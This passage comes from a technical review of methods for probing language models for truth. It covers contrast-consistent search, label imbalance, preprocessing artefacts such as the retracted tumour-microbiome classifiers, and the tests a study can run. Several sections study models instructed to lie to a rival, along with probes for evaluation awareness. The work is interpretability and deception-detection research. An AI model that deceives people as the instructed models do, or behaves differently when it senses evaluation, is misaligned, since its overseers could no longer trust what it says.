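These results could mean that a model has a single representation of truth and that prompts add noise around it. Jayabahu's experiments give some support for this. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B in a game where the prompt states a secret bit (0 or 1), which the model should tell to an ally but lie about to a rival. Jayabahu worded the instruction to deceive in 14 ways, trained probes for the true bit on conversations with the ally, and tested the probes on conversations with the rival.

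| Probe | AUROC across the 14 wordings |
|---|---|
| Trained anew for each wording | 0.080 to 1.000 |
| Trained once on a reference wording | 0.875 to 1.000 |

For one wording, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the reused probe scored 0.986 on the same conversations, although both scored perfectly on new conversations with the ally. Most of the apparent effect of the wording therefore came from retraining the probe. A usable direction was present under all 14 wordings, but training on one wording did not always find it.

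Because the prompt states the bit, the reused probe may only be detecting a copy of it. In another experiment, Gemma 2 9B had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The AUROC of a direction from the original game then fell to 0.282 on conversations with the rival, while probes trained on the new task reached 1.000.

A change of format can also make a truth probe fail at some layers but not others. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say? (2026)* applied a probe trained on plain text to statements in a chat format. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 but no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

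The other reading is that there is no single truth direction. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed the difference between the average true and false activations separately for prompts that asked the model to be honest and prompts that asked it to lie. Taking the difference removes any constant effect of the prompt. Once true and false statements had separated, the two directions were roughly parallel, but they then rotated until they were nearly opposite in later layers. The pattern held across a wide range of the 156 lying prompts tested. If the two differences are exactly opposite and equally long, they average to zero, so averaging over the prompts would remove a signal that is clear within each.

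But a rotation like this can also occur when the truth representation stays the same. Yang and colleagues kept only the cases where the model lied as instructed, so its answer was always the reverse of the truth. If late layers represent both the truth and the answer the model is about to give, then g is the truth and h is the answer, and the gaps become nearly opposite when the answer dominates. Jayabahu's results show that this is possible. In a version of Gemma trained to deceive the rival, probes trained only on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 at the last layer, but probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000.

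*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) found that adding background text to a prompt changed the direction between true and false completions. The directions with and without the added text were nearly at right angles in early layers and more closely aligned in middle layers, but never identical. However, the paper compared completions that supported a statement with completions that refuted it, one statement at a time. Each difference therefore contains the offset between supporting and refuting as well as the truth gap, and the added text could have changed either. Noise in individual statements would also keep the angle above zero, even if the average truth gap stayed the same.

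*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes a middle position, in which some truth directions are general and others work only in particular domains. Probes often transferred poorly from one domain to another, but a probe trained on all the domains together performed well, which fits this position better than either extreme. The part of a truth gap that varies between templates may therefore be a nuisance in one dataset and part of the truth signal in another. EleutherAI's VINC-S favours directions that give paraphrases similar scores, so it would tend to keep g and ignore h. That is desirable if h is polarity or the model's planned answer, but if the model's representation of truth is partly context-specific, VINC-S would discard some of the truth signal.

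## Can preprocessing make a probe look as if it tracks truth?

The corrections described so far mostly fail by deleting a signal, but a correction can also let a classifier succeed for the wrong reason. It may create a pattern that the raw data did not contain, or it may remove a large nuisance and expose a real pattern other than the one the researchers want to measure. A dispute about microbes in tumours seems to involve both problems.

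### Accurate classifiers from a table of zeros

In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) searched the DNA and RNA sequences of 17,625 samples from cancer patients for fragments of microbes. They trained classifiers to recognize each type of cancer by its microbes, and most were 95% to 100% accurate. Because the data came from several sequencing centres, the team normalized the microbe counts with Voom-SNM before training. Voom converts the counts to logarithms, and SNM estimates and removes the effects of the centre and other technical variables.

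The centres handled different mixes of cancers. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* that ten cancer types came only from the University of North Carolina, while Washington University handled only four types. Adjusting for centre therefore shifts some cancers differently from others.

Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023) point out in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* that Voom turns zeros into other numbers, even for a microbe that no sample contains. In its standard form, Voom adds 0.5 to each count, divides by the sample's total in millions and takes the base-2 logarithm, so a zero becomes −1 in a sample with 1 million fragments and −3 in a sample with 4 million. Subtracting averages to adjust for centre would have left a column of zeros unchanged, but it introduces more artificial differences into the transformed values.

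One of the affected microbes was *Hepandensovirus*, which infects crustaceans. The data contained only two fragments of it, both from one sample. After normalization, 71 of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer, had exactly the same value for the virus, and only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low. The virus became the most important feature in a classifier for this cancer. The original team replied that the difference in normalized values was only 0.006, but a classifier that splits data at a threshold can use a difference of any size.

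Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, tested whether classifiers could identify cancer types from such artefacts alone. They selected 66 genera and 12,803 tumours for which every raw count was zero, then used the original team's code to train classifiers for 32 cancer types on the normalized values for those entries. The median sensitivity was 0.94 and the median specificity 0.90. For 14 of the 32 cancers, the new classifier did at least as well as the published one.

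Every row of the raw table was identical, so these genera could not have distinguished the cancers. Normalization must have introduced the information, either from the centres or from the other counts in each sample. Gihawi and colleagues could not determine exactly which step went wrong.

### The original team's reply

Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) reply in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* that the normalization was not given the cancer type. This does not answer the objection, because the centre carries much of the information about cancer type.

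Their main test is more informative. They trained classifiers on raw and normalized data separately within each of seven sequencing centres. The two sets of classifiers had equivalent AUROCs and relied on similar genera. The results were also similar when they used ConQuR, a correction designed for microbiome data, and when they used only 184 bacterial genera that another laboratory had found in a carefully decontaminated set of tumours.

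Within one centre, normalization cannot turn differences between centres into a cancer signal. The test therefore shows that the raw counts already differ between cancers, but it does not show that the classifiers trained across centres are valid. The team also found that performance fell when they scrambled the cancer labels. But performance would also have fallen if the signal were artificial, because scrambling breaks the link between the labels and any pattern in the data.

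Raw counts can also differ between cancers for reasons unrelated to microbes. When Gihawi and colleagues recounted the fragments in bladder cancer samples, 98.5% of the published counts of ten or more were at least ten times too high. In one tumour, the published count for *Streptococcus* was 327,985, while their recount gave 1. They attribute the excess to human DNA that the software mistook for bacterial DNA. Human DNA differs between tumours, so such errors could distinguish cancers quite reliably. Comparisons within a centre would not reveal the problem. Sepich-Poore and colleagues dispute how widespread the errors were. They found human contamination in only about 1% of the genomes in their database, and still found differences between cancers after stricter filtering.

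*Nature* retracted the original paper in June 2024. Zhu and colleagues blame both the human DNA and the normalization, but they don't conclude that tumours contain no microbes. Stricter methods still find human papillomavirus in cervical cancer, for example.

The normalization problem persisted after the retracted paper. In *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome*, Coster, Margalit and colleagues (2026) examined a follow-up dataset on fungi in which the inflated counts were largely corrected but Voom-SNM was still used. The fungus *Parastagonospora* was the third most important feature for telling prostate tumours from normal tissue, although 665 of the 666 samples contained none of it and the other contained a single fragment. Of the 351 samples on one side of a threshold in its normalized values, 332 were tumours.

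Tumours made up 94.6% of the samples the threshold selected, but they also made up about 90% of all the samples. The threshold selected 55% of the tumours and about 29% of the normal samples, so this artefact is weaker than the 94.6% figure suggests. For their own analysis, Coster and colleagues replaced Voom-SNM with 14 combinations of other methods and kept only the results that were significant in all of them.

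### Correcting the data before splitting them

Researchers often estimate a classifier's accuracy with cross-validation. They divide the data into parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. If they correct the data before dividing it, the training and test parts are no longer independent.

Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, simulated gene activity data in which two groups did not differ. They added a batch effect, corrected the whole dataset with ComBat, and then estimated the accuracy of classifiers by cross-validation. They also tested the classifiers on new data without a batch effect.

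| Relation between batch and group | Cross-validation estimate | Performance on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Partly confounded | Better than chance | Chance |
| Fully confounded | Often far worse than chance | Chance |

In the partly confounded case, the researchers had set ComBat to preserve differences between the groups, which can also make those differences look too certain. Part of the batch effect looked like a group difference, so ComBat preserved it. That part remained in both the training and test splits but was absent from the new data.

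In the fully confounded case, ComBat could not preserve the difference between the two groups and made their averages equal. If a group's ten corrected values average zero and nine of them average +0.1, the tenth must be −0.9. A classifier that learns from those nine that the group has high values will misclassify the tenth.

Neuroscientists have found the same effect in brain scans. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted whether a scan came from a man or a woman while controlling for brain size, which is larger in men on average. They used confound regression, which predicts each feature from the confound and subtracts the prediction. When they fitted the regression to the whole dataset, accuracy was sometimes significantly below chance. The bias disappeared when they fitted the regression within each round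 of cross-validation. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, another study of sex prediction from brain scans, found that fitting within each round gave estimates closer to performance on new data.

Snoek and colleagues also tried discarding scans until brain size no longer differed between the sexes. This made accuracy too high, because the discarded scans tended to be hard to classify. A researcher who discards questions to make a distractor unrelated to the correct answer could introduce the same bias.

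*Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* lists a bug in the original code, which normalizes the data before splitting it. This probably does little harm in a large balanced dataset, because each question contributes little to the average and computing the averages takes no labels. The bug could matter more for a supervised probe trained to separate true texts from false ones when nearly all the answers are the same. The answer word then nearly coincides with truth, as batch and group do in the fully confounded simulation.

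Choosing a probe's sign after seeing the results would make a bias toward below-chance scores harder to notice, because flipping the sign turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. The evidence for below-chance results comes from simulations and brain scans, and it is only a prediction that they also occur in contrast-pair probes.

### Leaked or revealed information?

Removing a confound from the features usually makes prediction harder, because the confound helps predict the answer. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two explanations for cases where performance improves instead. The correction may have removed a nuisance that was hiding real information (information-reveal), or it may have added information about the confound to the features (confound-leakage).

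To test whether a classifier's success comes from the features or from the correction, they shuffle each feature among the samples before applying the correction. The shuffled features contain no information about the answer, so if a classifier does well on them after the correction, the correction must have supplied the information.

| AUROC | Original features, no correction | Original features, corrected | Shuffled features, corrected |
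|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which bank customers will make a deposit | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Detecting ADHD from speech, with depression as the confound | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The bank example is deliberately extreme, because the researchers used the correct answer as the confound. The ADHD example is more realistic. It used 6,016 speech features from 126 people, and the depression score was strongly related to the diagnosis. A clinician who saw only the improvement from 0.71 to 0.91 might think the correction had produced a better test for ADHD.

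Leakage can occur when a feature has few possible values. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, and averages 0.50 in one group and 0.52 in the other. Subtracting each group's average gives −0.50 and +0.50 in the first group, but −0.52 and +0.48 in the second. A decision tree can identify the group from these small differences, although the original values barely distinguished the groups.

A single cut-off cannot separate the groups here, because their values alternate along the line. Hamdan and colleagues found leakage with decision trees, random forests, neural networks and other nonlinear methods. They found none with linear methods, though they don't rule it out. This fits the theorem behind LEACE, since subtracting the group averages makes the group means equal. A linear truth probe should therefore be much less prone to this kind of leakage than a neural network trained on the same activations.

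Better predictions after confound removal are, on their own, weak evidence of leakage. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports slightly better predictions after removing sex, age and education, and attributes the gain to leakage because these confounds were strongly correlated with the test scores. Removing confounds could also produce a small gain by revealing information they had obscured. A shuffling test would help distinguish these explanations.

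### What can the subtraction create in contrast pairs?

Group mean subtraction is safer than Voom-SNM in one respect. It subtracts the same amount from every pair difference, so it cannot create a ranking that was absent from the raw differences, although it can change the cut-off and the direction an unsupervised method chooses.

Rescaling can make a probe look as if it tracks truth. Farquhar and colleagues give a formula that divides the "Yes" and "No" activations by separate standard deviations, so a feature that both texts share, which would cancel in the raw difference, no longer cancels completely.

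For example, suppose both texts in a pair lie at +5 along some direction when the review is favourable and at −5 when it is hostile. The "Yes" texts also have noise with a standard deviation of 3.3, so the standard deviations are about 6 for "Yes" and 5 for "No". The raw differences contain only noise, so a probe along this direction would be 50% accurate. After rescaling, the difference averages 5/6 − 5/5 = −0.17 for favourable reviews and +0.17 for hostile ones, with noise of 0.55. With its sign chosen correctly, the probe would be 62% accurate, although it detects only the review's tone, not whether the answer fits it.

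CCS and the top-component method would be unlikely to select this direction alone, because both texts of a pair fall on the same side, but it could form part of the direction they select. Dividing both groups by the same number would avoid the problem. The problem follows from the algebra, but measuring its size would require an experiment on a language model.

The closest parallel to the sequencing centres is pooling several prompts before subtracting the means. Suppose the answer-token offset is 12 for one prompt and 8 for another, and the model does not represent truth. Subtracting the pooled means leaves +2 and −2. If 80% of the answers are "Yes" under the first prompt and 20% under the second, a probe that only distinguishes the prompts will be 80% accurate. The subtraction exposes a difference between the prompts that was already in the raw data. Biologists have seen the equivalent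 problem in real data, but this example for contrast pairs is also only a calculation.

### Getting the threshold and the sign from the labels

Suppose the offset is 10, the truth gap is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The raw differences centre on 12 for "Yes" questions and 8 for "No" questions, so a cut-off at zero labels nearly everything "Yes" and is 50% accurate on a balanced test set. Subtracting the test set's own means moves the centres to +2 and −2, and accuracy rises to 98%.

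The researchers needed labels to balance the test set, so the labels indirectly supplied the threshold. Someone with a single new question has no test set to average over and would have to use means from other questions.

This route makes a good direction look easier to use than it is. It cannot make a probe that ignores truth look as if it tracks truth, because such a probe scores 50% on a balanced set wherever the threshold is set. Angsten and Hays showed that CCS loses accuracy on unbalanced data in language models, but they did not measure how much of the loss came from the threshold alone.

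Researchers may also use the labels to set a probe's sign, by choosing whichever of its two readings is more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues call this step truth-disambiguation. If the probe's answers are random, its average accuracy after this choice is about 0.5 + 0.4/√n on n test questions.

| Test questions | Average accuracy of a guessing probe |
|---|---|
| 20 | 59% |
| 100 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 51% |

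Trying several probes and reporting the best one increases the bias. With 100 questions and 20 independent probes that guess at random, the best probe would score about 61% on average. Probes from neighbouring layers are not independent, so choosing the best of 20 layers would add less bias. Burns and colleagues chose among their ten training runs by the loss, which doesn't use labels, so only the choice of sign adds this bias to their results. The calculation applies to any two-way classifier, and CCS evaluations on language models routinely include the choice of sign.

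### Why untrained probes can be 75% accurate

A probe with a random direction can do much better than guessing. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) tested the untrained probes that CCS starts from. On some easy datasets, they averaged 75% accuracy after the better sign was chosen. The experiments used GPT-J and UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, and only included datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy.

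This is possible if truth accounts for much of the variation that remains after the subtraction. Let f be the share of the variance in the pair differences that is due to truth, and suppose the rest is bell-shaped noise spread evenly over many directions. On a large balanced test set, the average accuracy of a random probe is then

½ + arcsin(√f) / π

| Share of variance due to truth | Average accuracy of a random probe |
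|---|---|
| 1% | 53% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% |

Under this model, 75% accuracy means that truth, or something closely tied to the correct answer, makes up half of the remaining variance. Random directions are as likely to point towards "No" as towards "Yes", so the average accuracy would be 50% if the labels weren't used to choose the sign. That choice uses one bit of information from the labels and adds 25 percentage points, compared with four for a guessing probe on 100 questions.

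A trained probe with 75% accuracy on such a dataset may therefore have learned nothing. But Roger found that CCS did better than lucky random probes would. In a reply to the post, Burns agreed that random probes are a good baseline, but doubted that they would do so well on most models and datasets. Burns also noted that an improvement from 75% to 95% removes four fifths of the errors. Farquhar and colleagues later used random probes as a baseline in their comparisons.

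High accuracy doesn't show that CCS has found the truth direction. Roger deleted the direction CCS had found in UnifiedQA's activations and trained CCS again on what remained. Accuracy fell from 92% to 91% after one round and declined only slightly over 20 rounds. But deleting the direction of the difference between the average true and false activations reduced accuracy to about 50% in a single step.

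An example from the discussion below the post shows how both results can occur. If every true text lies at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false text at (−1, −1, …, −1), each axis separates them perfectly. After one axis is deleted, any remaining axis still separates them, but deleting the direction that joins the two points removes all the difference between them. The 20 accurate probes therefore don't have to represent 20 different kinds of truth.

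The probes also did not always satisfy the conditions that CCS trains for. On test data, the loss was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss a probe would get by outputting 0.4 for every text. Some of these probes were still accurate, so their accuracy can't have come from giving consistent probabilities to a statement and its negation.

### When agreement with another feature passes for truth

A probe can also look as if it tracks truth when it tracks another real signal. After the subtraction removes the answer-token offset, the strongest remaining contrast may be whether the answer word agrees with a salient feature of the question. If this feature points to the correct answer for a share q of the questions, a probe that tracks the agreement will have accuracy q.

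Suppose each prompt mentions an expert's opinion, and the expert is right 90% of the time. On raw activations, CCS would probably track the answer word and be 50% accurate on balanced questions. After the subtraction, it might track agreement with the expert and be 90% accurate. That accuracy would come from the expert's reliability, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that the subtraction had uncovered the model's knowledge.

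The shuffling test would not catch this error. The activations do contain the expert's opinion, so shuffling them among the questions before the correction would reduce the probe's accuracy to chance, as it would for a probe that tracked truth.

The experiments with Alice's opinion demonstrated this route in language models. Her opinions were random, so q was one half, and the probes' low accuracy revealed the problem.

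## How can a study check that the signal survived?

A single unlabelled set of questions isn't enough to separate the answer-token offset from the truth gap without further assumptions. A study can supply the missing information by adding, for example, a second set of questions or negated versions of the same ones.

### Two sets with different label shares

Suppose a researcher has two sets of questions with known label shares p₁ and p₂, and that s and t are the same in both sets. The mean pair differences are then

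m₁ = s + (2p₁ − 1)t  and  m₂ = s + (2p₂ − 1)t

Subtracting one from the other cancels s, so

t = (m₁ − m₂) / (2(p₁ − p₂))

In the film-review example, with an offset of 10 and a truth gap of 2, label shares of 0.9 and 0.5 give means of 11.6 and 10. Dividing their difference of 1.6 by 0.8 gives the truth gap of 2. The offset is then 11.6 − 0.8 × 2 = 10.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem learning from label proportions. *Estimating Labels from Label Proportions* (Quadrianto, Smola and colleagues, 2009) treats the mean of each set as an average of the class means, weighted by the label shares, and solves the resulting equations. In one example, the spam folder contains only spam and the inbox contains 10% spam. The crucial assumption is that each class looks the same in every set, so the spam in the inbox must resemble the spam in the folder.

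The main danger for contrast pairs is that s differs between the sets. If it differs by δ, the estimate of t is wrong by δ / (2(p₁ − p₂)), which is 1.25δ for shares of 0.9 and 0.5. A 10% change in an offset of 10 would cause an error of 1.25 in a truth gap of 2. With shares of 0.6 and 0.5, the error would be 5.

Sets from different sources could easily differ in this way. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, give the example of voters grouped by region, and find that methods designed for randomly formed groups do worse when the grouping is not random. A third set with a known label share would help check for this, because its mean should lie on the same straight line as the other two, at 10.8 for a share of 0.7. But if the offset rose linearly with the label share, all three means would still lie on a line and the check would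 miss the problem.

Errors in the label shares do less harm. The vector m₁ − m₂ points along t whatever the shares are, so finding the direction only requires knowing which set has more "Yes" answers. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) starts from such an ordering and estimates the shares from it. The shares matter more for the cut-off, which depends on s.

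Unlabelled sets also give a less precise estimate of t than the same number of labelled questions. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, two sets of 1,000 questions with shares of 0.9 and 0.5 estimate t about as precisely as 320 labelled questions, half with each answer. With shares of 0.6 and 0.5, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 20 labelled questions.

A study can also use the two sets to score a finished probe without labels for individual questions, in line with Lu and colleagues' result on estimating a classifier's error. Suppose a probe answers "Yes" to 82% of the questions in the first set and 50% in the second. If its error rates are the same in both sets, it must answer "Yes" to 90% of the "Yes" questions and 10% of the "No" questions. A probe that responds to some other difference between the sets, such as their topic, could wrongly get a good score.

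### Adding the negation of every question

Asking every question in two opposite forms, as suggested earlier, fixes the label share at ½ without any labels. One form can simply be the negation of the other, which reverses the correct answer. Suppose negation also changes the answer-token offset by r. Apart from noise, the pair differences are

Plain question: s + yt

Negated question: s + r − yt

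They average s + r/2, because the truth terms cancel. Subtracting this average leaves

Plain question: yt − r/2

Negated question: r/2 − yt

The full truth gap survives whatever the original label share, but polarity is now a distractor. If r is perpendicular to t and half the plain questions have the answer "Yes", the distractor has a variance of |r|²/4. It becomes the top component when r is more than twice as long as t. With an offset of 10 and a truth gap of 2, this happens if negation changes the offset by more than 40%.

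If the answer to every plain question is "Yes", only t − r/2 and its opposite remain. A probe will find this direction, but the data don't determine how much of it is truth. Centring the plain and negated questions separately would remove r, but it would also shrink the truth variance by the factor 4p(1 − p) again. The experiments on polarity suggest that negation can also change the truth gap.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, use matched statements to evaluate CCS probes, not to improve them. Each pair has a safe statement and a harmful one, such as a stereotype and its denial. They append "Yes" and "No" to both, which gives four texts, and train an ordinary CCS probe on centred activations. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probe's outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and q⁺ and q⁻ its outputs for the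 harmful one. Their two measures are

Contradiction Index = p⁺q⁺ + p⁻q⁻

Polar Consistency = ±½[(p⁺ − q⁻)² + (p⁻ − q⁺)²]

Polar Consistency is positive if the probe favours the same statement with both answer words, and negative if it doesn't. Values near zero are good for both measures. In one of the paper's illustrations, the probe accepts both statements, with outputs of 0.74 and 0.26 for the safe one and 0.84 and 0.46 for the harmful one. The Contradiction Index is then 0.74 and Polar Consistency is −0.21.

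One study tested 16 models and replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" as a control. In the larger models, this changed Polar Consistency by 0.27 and the Contradiction Index by 0.32 on average. The differences between negated and reworded statements were only 0.03 and 0.07. The measures therefore seem to depend on what "not" means rather than merely on the presence of an extra word.

However, a probe that tracks the polarity distractor would also do well on both measures. Suppose it outputs 0.9 for plain statements with "Yes" and negated statements with "No", and 0.1 for the other texts. Its Polar Consistency is 0 and its Contradiction Index is 0.18, the same as for a truth probe with the same confidence. Measuring accuracy would reveal this, because about half of the safe statements and half of the harmful ones in the dataset built with "not" contain that word. The probe would therefore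 separate safe from harmful statements with only about 53% accuracy.

### Measuring the offset separately

If a question has no true answer, the model's credence y should be zero and the average pair difference should be s alone. Such questions would serve as negative controls, as in biology. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) creates suitable statements from invented names, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Soldovadago. A program generates the names by imitating the letter sequences of real ones. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checks invented places against a geographic database and web searches, but warns that this can't guarantee a name is absent from a model's training data.

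A model may also lean towards "No" whenever it doesn't recognise a name. If y averaged −0.5, the researcher would measure s − 0.5t, which is 9 instead of 10 in the film-review example. Adding negated versions could cancel this tendency, but the estimate would then be s + r/2.

Attempts to correct bias in models' output probabilities have had a similar problem. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) estimates a model's bias towards an answer by replacing the question with a content-free input such as "N/A". *Batch Calibration* (2023) shows how this can fail when the task compares two texts. If both are "N/A", they match, so the model favours the answer that one follows from the other. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) got much better results with random words from the task's subject area than with random English words. These studies suggest that questions used to estimate s should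 closely resemble the real ones, although they didn't measure activations.

Political opinions may be a poor choice, because when Canavan and colleagues mixed them with mathematical solutions, no method reliably gave confident scores to the solutions and intermediate scores to the opinions.

A study doesn't need unanswerable questions if it uses the small reference set of labelled, balanced questions suggested earlier. With 100 questions and noise of standard deviation 1, the cut-off along t would typically be off by 0.1, which is negligible when the group centres are 2 away from it on either side.

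Such a set is less useful for finding the direction. An error of 0.1 in each of 4,096 dimensions gives an error vector about 6.4 long, and subtracting the estimated offset leaves this error in every pair difference. The direction of greatest spread around zero would then align with the error instead of t. Standard PCA centres the data again, which would remove the error but also the part of the truth signal the researcher was trying to protect. Noise in real activations is probably concentrated in fewer dimensions, so a smaller set than this calculation suggests may be enough.

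### Changing what the probe optimizes

Another approach is to keep the subtraction but search for a different kind of direction. Schouten and Bloem look for directions along which the two texts of a pair differ a lot compared with how much the activations vary overall. Let X⁺ and X⁻ be matrices whose rows are the centred "Yes" and "No" activations, let X contain the rows of both, and let D = X⁺ − X⁻. Their first method solves

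(DᵀD − XᵀX) v = μv

This is an eigenproblem. Its solutions are directions v that the matrix only stretches or reverses, and the eigenvalue μ is the amount of stretching. Multiplying out the matrices cancels the terms that involve only one kind of text and leaves

−(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺) v = μv

The direction with the largest eigenvalue is the one along which the two texts in each pair lie most strongly on opposite sides of the centre. Starting from the sums X⁺ + X⁻ gives the same directions in reverse order. The second method compares the variances by taking their ratio, which means solving DᵀDv = ωXᵀXv.

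The table shows accuracies on Llama-2-7b for some of the paper's datasets. The task in SNLI, as in RTE, is to judge how two sentences are logically related. The CCS column gives the range over 30 random starts.

| Dataset and token | CCS | Top component | Difference method | Ratio method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, full stop | 98–99% | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 92–93% | 53% | 93% | 93% |
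| SNLI, answer | 49–90% | 77% | 82% | 73% |
| COPA, answer | 51–68% | 54% | 53% | 52% |
| RTE, answer | 46–61% | 49% | 50% | 50% |

The new methods match CCS on datasets where CCS is reliable, and they don't depend on a random start. They also do badly where CCS does badly, but their eigenvalues help explain why. For Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest. For COPA and SNLI, several are of similar size, which suggests that the pairs differ in more than one feature. But a single large eigenvalue doesn't prove that the method found a truth direction, since it could belong to a distractor that became dominant because the labels were unbalanced.

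Schouten and Bloem centre the activations first, so neither method protects the truth signal from the subtraction. If the truth gap is split evenly between the two texts, its eigenvalue in the difference method shrinks by the usual factor 4p(1 − p). In the earlier example with a distractor of variance 1.5, both methods would switch to the distractor at a label share of about 0.895, the same as for the top-component method, if the distractor is also split evenly and the noise is equal in all directions.

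Leaving out the centring wouldn't help. If the offset were 10, at right angles to a truth gap of 2, the first direction would mostly follow the answer word. At p = 0.9, the second direction would keep about 35% of truth's balanced variance, compared with 36% after centring.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, propose a loss that makes the tradeoff in CCS explicit:

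Loss = (λ − 1)σ_d² + λσ_m²

Here σ_d² is the mean square of the pair differences along the probe's direction, and σ_m² is the mean square of the pair sums. The parameter λ sets how much the probe favours large differences over small sums. This is the top-component method at λ = 0 and is equivalent to Schouten and Bloem's difference method at λ = ½.

Fry and colleagues tested the loss on five datasets and three models, taking activations from two parts of one of the models.

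| Probe | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| CCS | 71.1% |
| New loss, λ chosen to imitate CCS | 71.8% |
| New loss, λ chosen for accuracy | 75.6% |
| Top component | 73.1% |
| Random direction | 63.9% |
| Supervised probe | 86.7% |

The 75.6% overstates how well the method works without labels, because choosing λ for accuracy requires them. Three of the 20 combinations of dataset and activations account for about four fifths of the average gain over CCS, and in all three the best λ was zero. Most of the improvement therefore comes from switching to the top-component method where CCS fails. The new loss also uses normalized activations, so unbalanced labels still reduce σ_d² along t.

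### A sequence of tests for probes

All of these designs rely on assumptions, so researchers should also test directly whether the signal survived. The tests below need labels, so researchers have to run them on a task with known answers and assume the results carry over to the task they care about.

Researchers can **vary the label share** by discarding questions from a labelled dataset, creating training sets with shares of, say, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. The training sets should be the same size, so that a shortage of data doesn't look like an effect of imbalance, and every probe should be tested on the same balanced set. If AUROC falls as the labels become less balanced, the subtraction is probably weakening the truth signal enough for the probe to pick up a distractor instead. If AUROC is low even at 0.5, imbalance is not the main problem. If it stays high at 1, the probe may be using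 graded credences or another feature related to the answer. This test misses a distractor that predicts the answer equally well at every label share. It also misses imbalance within topics or prompts if the overall share is balanced.

Researchers can compare raw, centred and projected activations by training both an unsupervised and a supervised probe on each version of the pair differences, using balanced labels. They should fit the projection on raw data and centre the result before training the unsupervised probe. For the raw version, they have to turn off the centring built into standard PCA.

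| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The unsupervised probe fails on raw data but works on centred data | The answer word was hiding the truth signal |
| It fails on centred data but works on projected data | The strength of the answer-word effect varies between questions |
| It fails on all versions, but the supervised probe works | The truth signal remains, but another contrast is stronger |
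| The supervised probe works on centred data but fails on projected data | The projection deleted much of the truth gap |
| The supervised probe fails even on raw data | This layer has no usable linear signal to preserve |

Subtracting one constant vector from all the differences shouldn't affect a supervised probe that can set its own cut-off. If the probe's results on raw and centred data differ noticeably, the cause may be an error, rescaling the two groups separately, or subtracting different means for different prompts. The comparison doesn't show whether the probe is detecting truth or another feature that predicts the same answers.

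Researchers can calculate the means on the training set, freeze them, and score each test question on its own. If accuracy is lower than with the test set's own means but AUROC isn't, the probe was getting its cut-off from the test set. If AUROC is lower too, the correction probably subtracts different means from different prompts or clusters. This check won't detect a distractor that is present in both the training and test data.

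A stricter check scores each completed text separately rather than the difference between two texts. Fry and colleagues found that on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, a CCS probe's 0.5 threshold did not cleanly separate true texts from false ones. A probe can therefore choose well between two answers without being able to judge a single statement.

**A study can report AUROC beside accuracy.** A high AUROC with low accuracy points to a misplaced cut-off, while low values of both suggest that the probe has the wrong direction or that no signal is left. High accuracy with an AUROC near 0.5 can occur when most test questions have the same answer and the probe nearly always gives it. Readers can't tell from either number which feature the probe uses.

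The probe's confidence can't replace these measures. On BoolQ, Fry and colleagues found that a CCS probe on UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the question, was more confident than one on its decoder, which produces the answer. But the encoder probe was 52% accurate and the decoder probe was 98% accurate.

**A study can test random directions and shuffled labels.** Random directions should go through the same preprocessing and choice of sign as the trained probe. In the experiments by Fry and colleagues, CCS averaged 21 points above guessing but only 7 points above random directions. On GPT-Neo, CCS scored 55.1% and random directions scored 56.0%. A trained probe that doesn't beat random directions shows no benefit from training. But random directions can score well when truth is prominent, so a small gap doesn't mean the truth signal is absent.

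Shuffling the labels tests whether the procedure could have produced a high score by chance. Noël did this for published evaluation-awareness scores by randomly swapping the two prompts in each pair before averaging the differences. The resulting directions contained no systematic information about evaluation, but they reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, partly because the procedure reports the best layer and ignores the sign.

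This swapping doesn't work as a control for CCS or the top-component method. Swapping the texts after centring leaves the CCS loss unchanged and has almost no effect on the top component, because neither depends on which text comes first. Swapping them before centring prevents the subtraction from removing the answer-token offset. Researchers can instead shuffle the correct answers among the test questions, choose the sign and layer again, and repeat this many times. If the real score is not clearly higher than the shuffled scores, the choice of sign and layer could explain it.

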